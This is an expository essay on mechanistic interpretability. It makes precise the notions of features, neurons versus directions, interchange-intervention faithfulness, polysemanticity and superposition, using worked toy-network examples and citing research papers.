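# Modular features, polysemantic neurons and graded faithfulness: making three interpretability concepts precise

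## Neurons, features and interventions: what has to be made precise

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its output from its input. People design the training procedure, but the procedure sets the network's internal numbers, and nobody writes down the method that results. Researchers try to recover that method by examining and altering the network's internal parts. The practice is older than its name. As Barez, Wu and colleagues recount in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and others were discussing in 1986 how a network can spread one concept over many units. Around 2015, researchers inspecting individual units in language networks found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length.

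Researchers describe findings like these by saying that a neuron means something, that a network contains a feature, or that an explanation is mostly right. These statements sound like reports of fact, but their terms are loose, and it is unclear what observation would show each statement to be false.

### Neurons and directions

A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products, and in most networks applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. The neuron's output for a given input is called its activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer, listed in order, form a vector. For a layer of 16 neurons, this vector is a point in a 16-dimensional space with one axis per neuron.

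A direction in that space need not run along an axis. The value along a direction is a weighted sum of the layer's activations. A single neuron's activation is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a two-neuron network that shows why the difference between a neuron and a direction matters. The network receives two truth values, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and computes whether both are true. A true first input adds 0.94 to the first neuron and 0.34 to the second. A true second input adds −0.34 to the first neuron and 0.94 to the second. The network then adds the two activations and outputs "true" if the sum exceeds 1.8, which gives the right answer in all four cases. Both inputs affect both neurons, so neither neuron represents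 a single input. Yet the direction (0.94, 0.34) recovers the first input. The sum of 0.94 times the first activation and 0.34 times the second is, up to rounding, 1 when the first input is true and 0 when it is false, whatever the second input is.

### Three loose claims

People usually say "this neuron means X" after looking at which inputs raise its activation. In the two-neuron network, the first neuron's activation is 0.94 when only the first input is true, 0.60 when both are, 0 when neither is, and −0.34 when only the second is. An observer could reasonably call it the neuron for the first input, but that label leaves out the effect of the second input. A neuron in a large network may also be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. A definition of "means X" has to state whether the phrase still applies in these cases.

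In the claim "the network contains feature X", both "feature" and "contains" need to be made precise. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that "feature" sometimes refers to an internal part of the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Researchers also disagree about which internal parts count as features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists single neurons, linear directions and the nodes of a circuit (a subnetwork responsible for some behaviour), and attributes this variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis.

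To check whether a network "contains" a property, researchers often train a probe, a second model that predicts the property from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but only an intervention can settle whether the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024) illustrate the difference in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* with block letters thrown into a pond. A sufficiently good instrument might recover the word from the ripples, even though the pond does nothing with it.

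Calling an explanation "mostly right" is precise only if we say what we are counting. An explanation could predict the network's output on 95% of inputs while describing intermediate steps that never take place. Another could get the steps right but fail on a few rare inputs. People would call both "mostly right", but one could be much more useful than the other to anyone who wanted to modify the network.

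*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to define these notions together, and it bases all of them on the theory of cause and effect. The group circulated a first version in 2023 and published the finished paper in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

### Why the weights explain so little

Anyone with a neural network's weights can compute every activation on every input. Geiger and colleagues grant that, in an obvious sense, researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a model. The weights even provide a good causal account, because anyone who changes one can work out exactly what effect the change has.

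A complete list of a network's weights doesn't help anyone understand the network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, note that a programmer can define a network that learns to recognise objects in fewer than 100 lines of code, and that training then leaves it with millions of weights. Even with all those weights, they write, nobody they know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that understanding, at least so far, requires a compact description. Their example is tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games and a strategy of three rules that never loses. A table of all the games would contain everything the rules do, but few people would learn to play from it. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point formally. Under its definition, any circuit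 is a valid interpretation of itself, though not a very useful one.

So an explanation has to leave things out, and it can leave out the wrong ones. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes the process that actually produces the network's behaviour. The interesting explanations lie between a list of the weights, which is perfectly faithful but too long to understand, and a one-sentence story about a language model, which is short but may be entirely made up.

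Researchers disagree about whether good short explanations exist for large networks. Lillicrap and Kording suspect that they may not, because a network that recognises images has absorbed a lot of detail about the world, and such detail does not compress. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) is more hopeful: nothing guarantees a satisfying description, but it seems reasonable to expect some description shorter than a full list of weights and activity values. Neither position has been proved. If the pessimists are even partly right, nearly all short explanations of large networks will be approximations, and it will be important to say how accurate each one is.

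### An algorithm and an alignment

Comparing a short explanation with a network requires putting both in the same form, and Geiger and colleagues use causal models for this. A causal model consists of variables, the values each variable can take, and a rule for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism and holds its variable at a chosen value, while everything downstream runs as usual. A neural network is already a causal model, with neurons as variables and weighted sums as mechanisms. The proposed explanation, called the high-level algorithm, is a second, much smaller causal model whose variables a person can understand.

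The standard example is the hierarchical equality task. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct output is "true" if both pairs show the same relation, meaning that the shapes match within both pairs or within neither. Psychologists have long used versions of this task to test abstract reasoning. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees succeed at it, while other primates and pigeons have not been shown to. It also reports that some cognitive scientists argued that neural networks could not generalise in the way the task requires. The task is still used to test interpretability methods. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses a version in which each object is a list of four numbers.

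The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. Y1 is true if the first pair is equal, Y2 is true if the second pair is equal, and the output is true if Y1 equals Y2.

Geiger, Harding and Icard also print the weights of a network small enough to check by hand. Let a triangle be 0 and a square be 1. The first layer has four neurons. Neuron 1 computes the first shape minus the second and neuron 2 the second minus the first, with ReLU turning negative results into zero. Both are therefore 0 when the first pair matches, and one of them is 1 when it doesn't. Neurons 3 and 4 treat the second pair in the same way. Write d1 for the sum of neurons 1 and 2, and d2 for the sum of neurons 3 and 4. The rest of the network computes

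|d1 − d2| − 0.99 × (d1 + d2)

and again replaces negative results with zero. A final value of 0 stands for "true" and a positive value for "false".

An alignment connects the algorithm to the network. It assigns a group of network parts to each variable of the algorithm and gives a rule for translating that group's activations into a value of the variable. Here Y1 is assigned neurons 1 and 2, and it is true when their activations are equal. Y2 is assigned neurons 3 and 4 under the same rule. The second layer of neurons corresponds to nothing in the algorithm, so the alignment leaves it out.

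### Swapping a value

So far the alignment is only a proposal. The network gives the right answer on every input, but many other algorithms would too, so correct answers cannot show that it computes Y1 and Y2 along the way. An interchange intervention, also known as activation patching, tests whether it does. The experimenter runs the network on one input, the base, while fixing some internal part to the value it takes on another input, the source. Making the same swap in the algorithm predicts what the network will output if the alignment is right.

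On the base input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), the algorithm sets Y1 to true and Y2 to false, so it outputs false. On the source input (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), the first pair does not match, so Y1 is false. Copying that value of Y1 into the run on the base makes Y1 and Y2 both false, and because they agree, the algorithm now outputs true. If the alignment is right, copying the activations of neurons 1 and 2 from the source run into the base run should flip the network's output as well.

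| Run | Neurons 1 to 4 | Final value | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | false |
| Source | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | false |
| Base, with neurons 1 and 2 from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0 | true |

It does, so the network passes the trial. The network outputs "false" on both the base and the source, so the "true" after the swap cannot have been carried over from either run. It appears only because the later layers combine one relation from the source with one from the base.

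One trial proves little, so the experimenter runs many. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. With two possible shapes there are 16 inputs and 256 ways to pick a base and a source, and copying neurons 1 and 2 passes all 256. A worse alignment scores lower on the same network. Suppose someone proposed that neuron 1 alone carries Y1, because it is active only when the first pair differs. That alignment passes the trial in the table, since neuron 2 is 0 in both runs. It fails when the source begins with (triangle, square), because neuron 2 is active for that mismatch and was not copied. Over all 256 pairs it passes 176, or 68.75%.

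The network makes no errors in this example, so the score measures the explanation, not the network's skill at the task. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example, in which a network is right on all four of its possible inputs but scores 81.25% against the proposed algorithm. The measure is still current, and *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded metric of faithfulness. It belongs to a wider family of such measures.

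A low score can also come from intervening along the wrong axes, even when the network has the right structure. In the two-neuron network, suppose the base is (false, true) and we copy the first neuron's activation from the source (true, true). The algorithm predicts "true", because both inputs are now true. But the network's activations become 0.60 and 0.94, their sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, and the output stays "false". If we instead copy the value along the direction (0.94, 0.34) and leave the value at right angles to it unchanged, the activations become 0.60 and 1.28, their sum is 1.88, and the output changes to "true" as predicted.

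The networks so far were designed to pass. In their 2023 paper on finding alignments, Geiger and colleagues trained a three-layer network on hierarchical equality until it made no errors, then compared three algorithms that all solve the task perfectly. One computes both pair relations, one computes only the relation of the first pair, and one stores only the identity of the first object and computes the rest in the final step. In the first layer, the algorithm with both relations reached an accuracy of 1.00, and the one with only the first relation reached 0.99. These results are compatible because the second algorithm is the first with a variable left out. The algorithm that stores the first object stayed at about 0.5, which is roughly chance.

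All the high scores came from directions. When the experimenters aligned the two-relation algorithm with whole neurons, a search over groups of neighbouring neurons reached only 0.60, and the neuron-aligned version closest to the successful directions reached 0.73. The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because an optimiser chose them to raise this score and had far more candidates to choose from than the neuron search did. Even so, the gap is wide, and it fits what *Parasite Features* (2026) reports as the usual view, that it is too strong to assume a network's concepts line up with individual neurons.

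## What makes a neuron polysemantic

Researchers first noticed polysemantic neurons by looking at which inputs activated them. In 2017 Chris Olah and colleagues studied individual neurons in an image network. Some had one clear subject, but others seemed to represent "strange mixtures of ideas", including one that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) reports an earlier case in the supplementary material of a 2016 paper by Nguyen and colleagues. Olah's group returned to the subject in a 2020 essay, *Zoom In*. A neuron that is active for both cats and cars is now a stock example, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) uses it to explain why neurons make poor units of analysis.

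Geiger and colleagues trace the idea behind polysemantic neurons to work on distributed representation in the 1980s, including Paul Smolensky's in 1986. A distributed representation spreads one concept over many neurons. If a network spreads many concepts over the same neurons, each neuron helps represent several of them. But a concept can also be spread over neurons that represent nothing else. In the hand-written equality network described earlier, a group of neurons represents only the relation of the first pair, so that representation is distributed but its neurons are monosemantic.

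Neuroscientists usually call polysemanticity "mixed selectivity", according to the *Polytope Lens* paper. They have had the tools to identify and study it only for the last decade or two.

### Three definitions

Researchers use "polysemantic" in at least three senses and often don't say which they mean.

In the most common sense of the term, a neuron is polysemantic because of what it responds to. The *Polytope Lens* paper defines polysemantic neurons as those that fire in response to many different unrelated features. To apply this definition, a researcher runs the network on many inputs and checks which ones raise the neuron's activation.

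A second sense is about representation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work with a model in which a layer's activation vector is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The activation of neuron k is then

f₁ × w₁ₖ + f₂ × w₂ₖ + …

where f₁ is the value of feature 1 and w₁ₖ is the component of its direction along the neuron's axis. The neuron is polysemantic if this component is non-zero for two or more unrelated features. Geiger and colleagues have something like this in mind when they write of neurons that participate in representing several concepts. So does *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which describes a polysemantic dimension as approximately a linear combination of several concepts.

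A neuron can also be polysemantic in a causal sense, meaning that it serves several computations that could run separately. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) come close to this view in *PURE*, where they hypothesise that polysemanticity arises because several circuits share one neuron.

These definitions often agree, but they can classify the same neuron differently. In the two-neuron network from the previous section, only the first input excites the first neuron, so the neuron is monosemantic under the response definition. It is polysemantic under the representation definition because the second input's direction has a component of −0.34 on that neuron.

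The difference between classifying neurons by response and by causal role is sharper in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022). Some neurons in its small networks respond to most of the features, so they are polysemantic by response. Yet together they appear to just tilt the output for each feature slightly upwards. For most features, their joint contribution starts below 0.005 and rises with a slope between 0.09 and 0.16 as the feature gets stronger. The paper's explanation is that a feature can have any strength from 0 to 1, so the best guess for its value is never exactly zero, even when the feature is probably absent. If that is right, these neurons make the same correction for every feature and so have a single causal role.

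The causal-role definition can also be too broad. Suppose a neuron responds only to dogs, and the network uses its activation both to name the breed and to guess that the photograph shows a park. The neuron serves two separable computations, but few people would call it polysemantic. To exclude it, the definition has to require that the computations use different features, which again raises the question of what the features are.

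Each definition also needs a threshold. Training rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so if any non-zero component counted, nearly every neuron in a trained network would be polysemantic. A definition based on responses must say how strong a response has to be to count. Researchers who look only at the hundred inputs that activate a neuron most will miss those that activate it moderately.

### Which features, and which of them are unrelated

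The number of features a neuron represents depends on the list of features used to count them, even when the network stays the same. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in the plane of the first two axes, and heads and tails have the values 1 and −1 on the third. If each axis is a neuron, the third neuron represents two of the five features, but only one on a list that has "result of the coin toss" as a single variable.

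The definitions also require the features to be unrelated. This requirement separates "polysemantic" from the older term "multifaceted", which Nguyen and colleagues used in 2016 for neurons that respond to many types of features. The *Polytope Lens* paper reserves "polysemantic" for neurons whose features are unrelated.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) argues that a neuron can confidently be called polysemantic if it combines input features that are independent random variables and do not interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can create artificial data that meets these conditions. In photographs or text, almost everything is related to something else, so whether a neuron is polysemantic becomes a matter of degree.

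Ivanov and colleagues suggest a test based on why features share space. A network might reuse the same dimensions for marine biology and abstract algebra because the two almost never appear in the same input and the context shows which one is meant. They regard this as a compression trick that an analyst would like to undo. The days of the week may instead share dimensions because the network needs to represent their order and the way Sunday leads back to Monday. Splitting them into seven features would throw that information away. The distinction is useful, but applying it requires knowing what the network does with the shared space, which is usually what the analyst is trying to find out.

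People may also misjudge what is related for a network. *Signal in the Noise* (Gong, Lai and colleagues) reports that polysemantic structure in language models carries over from one architecture and training regime to another, which would be unexpected if the pairings were accidents of one training run. The paper attributes the pattern to stable associations of meaning that people do not fully understand. A pairing that looks absurd may therefore reflect a regularity in the training data.

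### Turning the axes

Even with an agreed list of unrelated features, whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on the axes along which we read the layer. Geiger and colleagues show this with a variant of the two-neuron network that rotates in the opposite direction. Their network maps two binary features onto two neurons through a 20-degree rotation. Feature 1 alone produces activations of (cos 20°, −sin 20°), or about (0.94, −0.34), and feature 2 alone produces about (0.34, 0.94).

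Both neurons are polysemantic by the representation definition, because each feature has a non-zero component on both. We undo the rotation by computing two new coordinates. One is 0.94 times the first neuron's activation minus 0.34 times the second's, and the other is 0.34 times the first neuron's activation plus 0.94 times the second's.

| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | New coordinate 1 | New coordinate 2 |
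|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 0.94 | −0.34 | 1 | 0 |
| Feature 2 | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1.28 | 0.60 | 1 | 1 |

Each new coordinate holds exactly one feature. This layer has no superposition, because it has two features in two dimensions and the feature directions are at right angles (their dot product is 0.94 × 0.34 − 0.34 × 0.94 = 0). Reading one feature therefore picks up no interference from the other.

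The network doesn't need the neuron axes either. Its output neuron multiplies the two activations by 1.28 and 0.60 and checks whether the sum is 2. This undoes the rotation and adds the results, so the network computes whether both features are present. We could rewrite it with unrotated neurons and a plain sum, and it would then have only monosemantic neurons but behave identically on every input. Geiger and colleagues call a reversible rewriting of this kind a bijective translation.

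Polysemanticity depends on both the layer and the coordinates chosen for it. A rotation can make every neuron polysemantic while all the feature directions stay at right angles, so Shi and colleagues define superposition by the feature directions, not the neurons. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* likewise treats rotation as a separate cause of polysemanticity and excludes it from the analysis.

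Neuron axes are not always arbitrary. The two neurons in this example have no ReLU. If they had one, it would replace the −0.34 that feature 1 produces with zero, and undoing the rotation would give about 0.88 and 0.32 instead of 1 and 0. Feature 2 would appear to be present at about a third of its full strength when it was absent. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so it treats the neuron axes differently from all other directions. Researchers say that such a layer has a privileged basis. In such a layer, there is some reason to expect features to line up with neurons, and it makes sense to ask why they sometimes don't.

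### Sharing a neuron by accident

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that the network has too few neurons. A network that has to represent more features than it has dimensions must put some of those features in superposition. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that neurons can also become polysemantic when the network has more than enough of them. They call this incidental polysemanticity and describe the experiment in detail in their report *Incidental polysemanticity*.

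The network is an autoencoder, which learns to reproduce its input after passing it through a hidden layer. It has n features and m hidden neurons, where m is at least n. Each training input has one feature set to 1 and the others set to 0. Each feature has an encoding, a list of m weights that give its effect on each hidden neuron. The same weights carry the hidden activations to the output, where a ReLU sets negative values to zero. When feature i is the input, the output for feature j is therefore the dot product of their encodings, or zero if that product is negative.

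Perfect reproduction requires each encoding to have length 1 and no two encodings to have a positive product. Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies this. But two features can also share a neuron, one with a weight of 1 and the other with a weight of −1. Their product is −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the network still makes no error and the training loss does not favor either arrangement.

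Which one appears depends on the random starting weights. Training includes an L1 penalty, which charges the network for the total size of its hidden activations. This penalty, with strength λ, pulls every weight towards zero with the same force. The benefit of reproducing the feature pushes each weight up in proportion to its current size. The two forces balance at a weight of

λ / (1 − squared length of the encoding)

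Weights above this threshold grow and weights below it shrink. With a penalty of 0.01 and a squared length of 0.9, for example, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.2 would grow and one of 0.05 would shrink. As the encoding approaches its full length, the threshold rises and more weights fall below it and vanish, until only one neuron is left, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

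Two features collide when they have their largest weight on the same neuron, which happens to any given pair with probability 1/m. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and the neuron stops representing at least one of them. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the neuron can continue to represent both, making it polysemantic. There are about n²/2 pairs of features, so we should expect about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons at the end of training.

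The experiments used 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula predicts about 64 polysemantic neurons in the smallest layer and 4 in the largest. The observed counts followed the predicted trend, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. Adding neurons is therefore an inefficient way to remove polysemanticity. A network with 1,000 features needs only 1,000 neurons to give each feature its own, but by the formula it would need about 250,000 to reduce the expected number of accidentally polysemantic neurons to one.

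Undoing a rotation would not help here. Lecomte explained in a comment that the penalty is strong enough to align the encodings completely with the neuron axes. The features already lie along individual neurons, and some of them lie along the same one. (These neurons also divide the definitions, because one feature makes the activation positive and the other makes it negative. Only one of the two excites the neuron.)

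It is unclear how much this matters outside the toy network. Readers of *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on the features never appearing together. The objection is reasonable, because if both features that share a neuron are present, their contributions of 1 and −1 cancel and the network reproduces neither. One reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features appeared independently and often enough. The reply was that most pairs of unrelated features rarely appear together, and that the prediction was worth testing.

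The L1 penalty is another weak point because, by the report's own account, it is not commonly used and is not the main reason modern networks have a privileged basis. The 2024 paper broadens the case somewhat by adding neural noise as another cause. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* lists a related hypothesis, that noise added during training, such as randomly switching neurons off, leads to redundant representations.

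*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues for almost the opposite condition in sparse autoencoders, which learn to rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few directions. It argues that their units become polysemantic when two features are likely to appear together. It distinguishes this from correlation, since two independent features that are each present in 90% of inputs appear together in 81% of them. The results are compatible because features share a unit for different reasons in the two systems. A sparse autoencoder has to describe its input accurately with few active units, so it can activate one unit instead of two by merging features that usually appear together. In Lecomte's network, two features can share a neuron without increasing the error because they never appear together.

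If much of the polysemanticity in real networks is incidental, further training might remove it. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies so that the input to later layers is unchanged, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and training for a few more steps. The copies might then diverge until each represents one feature. The paper offers this only as an idea, and does not establish how much polysemanticity in real networks is incidental or whether anyone could tell from the trained weights alone.

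### Splitting a neuron by what feeds it

PURE, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, divides a polysemantic neuron in the analysis without changing the network. They assume that each feature reaches the neuron through its own circuit. For example, one neuron responds to both shaggy dogs and mazes. Its activation might be the same for both, but different neurons in the layer below should cause it in each case.

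PURE begins with the 100 images that activate the neuron most strongly. For each image, it scores every neuron in the layer below by multiplying that neuron's activation by the effect a small change in it would have on the neuron above. Suppose the neuron above adds the outputs of a fur detector and a grid detector. These output 5 and 0 on a photograph of a dog, and 0 and 5 on a maze. The neuron's activation is 5 both times, but the scores are (5, 0) for the dog and (0, 5) for the maze. PURE then clusters the lists of scores and treats each cluster as a "virtual neuron". A new image is assigned to the virtual neuron whose typical scores are closest to its own.

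Dreyer and colleagues applied this method to the second-to-last layer of three image classifiers from the ResNet family. It split one neuron into two features, lipstick and boars. It split another into white spots on dark round objects and white spots on birds' wings, which are arguably the same feature in two settings. They also found neurons that seemed close to monosemantic, including one for lines and one for coral.

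PURE checks its clusters with CLIP, a separate model that turns each image into a vector so that similar images lie close together. Its clusters separated the images better than those of an earlier method, which sorts images by the activations of the whole layer. Those activations reflect everything in the photograph, whereas PURE's scores reflect only what drives the neuron under study. For a neuron that responded to vegetation on the horizon, the earlier method could place two images far apart merely because one contained an aeroplane and the other a boat.

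This is good evidence that different inputs reach the neuron by different routes. It is weaker evidence that the neuron serves several functions, because PURE analyses only what feeds into it. A neuron that responds to dogs seen from the front and from the side probably receives the two views from different neurons below, and PURE could split it in two even if every later layer treats both views as "dog". To settle this, an experimenter would have to intervene on one virtual neuron at a time and see whether the effects differ. The paper's evaluation instead measures how similar the images look.

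### Putting a number on it

The same paper scores how polysemantic a neuron is. It takes the neuron's top 100 images, crops each one to the part that matters for the neuron, and places the crops in CLIP's space. A standard algorithm then sorts them into two clusters. The score for neuron k is

ρₖ(inter) − ρₖ(intra)

where ρₖ(inter) is the average distance between two crops in different clusters and ρₖ(intra) is the average distance between two crops in the same cluster. A high score means that the images form two distinct groups.

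Suppose that four crops lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 9 and 10. The clusters are {0, 1} and {9, 10}. The average distance is 9 between clusters and 1 within them, so the score is 8. If the crops lie at 0, 1, 2 and 3, there is no real gap, but the algorithm still produces two clusters and the score is 1. So the score can rank neurons, but a score above zero doesn't make a neuron polysemantic. The algorithm also sorts the crops into two clusters when a neuron has five unrelated subjects.

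The formula needs no explicit list of features because it uses CLIP to measure how related two subjects are. Two subjects count as unrelated if their CLIP embeddings are far apart, regardless of how the network under study processes them. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge assuming that models like CLIP are ideal indicators of what people find interpretable, and they propose tests with human judges.

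*Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) uses dataset labels instead. It counts a neuron as polysemantic if the neuron is salient for more than one concept. For each class in a dataset, it takes the 30% of neurons with the highest activations, then measures how much these groups overlap between classes. In GPT-2, the overlap for the two classes of the IMDB dataset was more than 60%, which the paper interprets as a high degree of polysemanticity.

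That reading seems too strong. Two random groups of 30% of the neurons would share about 30% of their members. More importantly, the IMDB classes are positive and negative film reviews, which are all in English and about films. A neuron that responds to talk of actors would be highly active for both classes but have only one meaning. The overlap does show that most of the neurons in each group are highly active for both classes, which supports the paper's wider argument against assigning a whole neuron to a single concept.

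*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies a related problem in language models and proposes a metric for it, R_lex, which applies to individual neurons. A neuron may be active for several concepts only because the words that trigger it have the same form. For example, a neuron that responds to "bank" in sentences about rivers and in sentences about money looks polysemantic to anyone who sorts its inputs by meaning. If it responds to the word regardless of its meaning, it has a single feature that was missing from the list.

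## Why superposition makes single neurons hard to explain

Rotating the axes can give every feature its own coordinate only if there are no more features than dimensions, because a space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as dimensions. According to the superposition hypothesis, trained networks often represent more features than dimensions, so the feature directions overlap.

### An exact definition

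In matrix form, the weighted sum of feature directions that makes up a layer's activations is

h = Wf

where f lists the values of d features on some input and h lists the activations of m neurons. W has one column for each feature, and that column is the feature's direction.

The features are in superposition if they meet three conditions. There are more of them than dimensions, so d is greater than m. Every column of W overlaps with at least one other, meaning that their dot product is not zero. And a single decoder can read every feature back from h to a stated tolerance. Shi and colleagues measure recovery by the share of each feature's variance that the decoder explains:

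R² = 1 − (average squared error ÷ variance of the feature)

A perfect decoder scores 1, and one that always outputs the feature's average scores 0. With a tolerance of 0.05, every feature needs a score of at least 0.95.

Without the condition on recovery, anyone could give a thousand features the same direction and claim that one neuron represents them all, even though no decoder could tell them apart. The condition on the number of features matters because overlap alone can be harmless. Suppose two features have the directions (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87) in a layer of two neurons. They overlap, yet subtracting 0.58 times the second activation from the first recovers feature 1 exactly. Shi and colleagues' own definition requires only overlap and recovery, and they count features per dimension separately. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses the word "superposition"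 only where there are more features than dimensions, and the case against explaining single neurons depends on this stricter use.

### Two features in one neuron

The smallest example has one neuron and two features, f₁ and f₂, with directions 1 and −1. Pairs of features shared a neuron in the same way in Lecomte and colleagues' experiment, but here both can be present at once. Each feature is independently 1 (present) with probability p and 0 (absent) otherwise, and the neuron's activation is f₁ − f₂. The decoder reads feature 1 by applying a ReLU to the activation, and feature 2 by applying a ReLU to the negative of the activation.

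| Features present | Probability | Activation | Decoder reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (1 − p)² | 0 | Neither |
| Feature 1 only | p(1 − p) | 1 | Feature 1 |
| Feature 2 only | p(1 − p) | −1 | Feature 2 |
| Both | p² | 0 | Neither |

The decoder goes wrong only in the last row, where it misses both features. The average squared error for each feature is therefore p². A feature that is present with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so

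R² = 1 − p² ÷ p(1 − p) = 1 − p ÷ (1 − p)

If each feature is present in 10% of inputs, the score is 0.89. At 1% it is 0.99, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder can only multiply the activation by a number and add a constant. The best such decoder explains a share of the feature's variance equal to the squared correlation between the feature and the activation. The two features are independent and each has variance v, so the activation has variance 2v and its covariance with feature 1 is v. The squared correlation is then v² ÷ (v × 2v), or 1/2, however rare the features are. The best linear guess for feature 1 is p plus half the activation. When only feature 2 is present, this guess is p − 0.5, although the true value of feature 1 is 0. The ReLU turns such incorrect negative values into zero, which a linear decoder cannot do.

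Choosing other directions for the two features would not raise the linear decoder's total score. If the directions are a and b, the same calculation gives scores of a² ÷ (a² + b²) and b² ÷ (a² + b²), which always add up to 1. A linear decoder can therefore recover only one feature's worth of variance from one dimension, however that variance is divided between the features.

### Why sparse features are worth overlapping

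Sharing the neuron causes an error whenever both features are present, while giving it to feature 1 alone causes an error whenever feature 2 is present. In Shi and colleagues' comparison, the total expected error is 2p² for sharing and p for dropping a feature, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.1, the errors are 0.02 and 0.1. The comparison slightly favors sharing because it assumes that the decoder guesses 0 for the dropped feature. If the decoder guesses the feature's average instead, the error from dropping it falls to p(1 − p), and sharing with this ReLU decoder is better only when p is below 1/3.

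Elhage and colleagues showed that training finds such arrangements without anyone designing them. Their networks are autoencoders like the one in Lecomte and colleagues' experiment, but with fewer hidden neurons than features and with a bias before the final ReLU:

restored values = ReLU(WᵀWf + b)

Each feature is zero with a chosen probability and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The training loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the importance of its feature.

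In one experiment, the network had to pass 20 features through 5 dimensions, and each feature was 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones perpendicular directions and did not represent the rest. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them, starting with the less important ones, which it at first placed in opposite pairs like the two features above. Without the final ReLU, the network represented only the five most important features, however sparse the features were.

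The explanation is that features are rarely active together. If each of 20 features is active 1% of the time, then about 82% of inputs have no active feature, 17% have exactly one and fewer than 2% have several. The training loss therefore depends mostly on reading single features correctly. With one feature active, the only harm from overlap is a false reading on an inactive feature. The ReLU removes that reading if it is negative, and a small negative bias removes it if it is slightly positive, though the bias also weakens the true readings. In the linear version, every overlap does harm whatever its sign, and Elhage and colleagues point out that the benefit of an extra feature never outweighs that harm.

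*Toy Models of Superposition* describes an experiment on networks with two features and only one dimension to represent them. The experiment varied the importance of the second feature from 0.1 to 10 and the share of the time that features are active from 100% to 1%. Depending on these values, the networks ignored the second feature, represented both features in the same dimension, or represented only the second. The change from one outcome to another was abrupt.

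### Five features in two neurons

When five equally important features shared two dimensions and each feature was active 5% of the time, the best networks arranged the feature directions as a regular pentagon. Training often settled on worse arrangements, so Elhage and colleagues ran it several times and kept the result with the lowest loss. If every direction has length 1 and the first lies along the axis of neuron 1, each feature at full strength contributes the following amounts to the two neurons.

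| Feature | Angle | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 216° | −0.81 | −0.59 |
| 5 | 288° | 0.31 | −0.95 |

To read feature 1, the decoder takes the dot product of the activations with the direction of feature 1. The result is 1 if only feature 1 is active, 0.31 if only feature 2 or 5 is active, and −0.81 if only feature 3 or 4 is active. The false readings from the other features are called interference. Adding a bias of −0.31 and then applying a ReLU removes the interference, but also reduces the true reading from 1 to 0.69, which the network can correct by lengthening the directions. Two neurons are therefore enough to represent five features, as long as only one is active at a time.

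Turning the axes does not separate these features. A neuron is free of a feature only if its axis is perpendicular to the feature's direction. The five directions lie along five different lines, and in a plane an axis is perpendicular to only one line. No rotation frees a neuron from more than one feature, so each neuron always represents at least four. (In larger layers some features can still have a neuron to themselves, as the coin toss does in the example of Ivanov and colleagues. But as soon as there are more features than neurons, some neuron has to serve more than one.)

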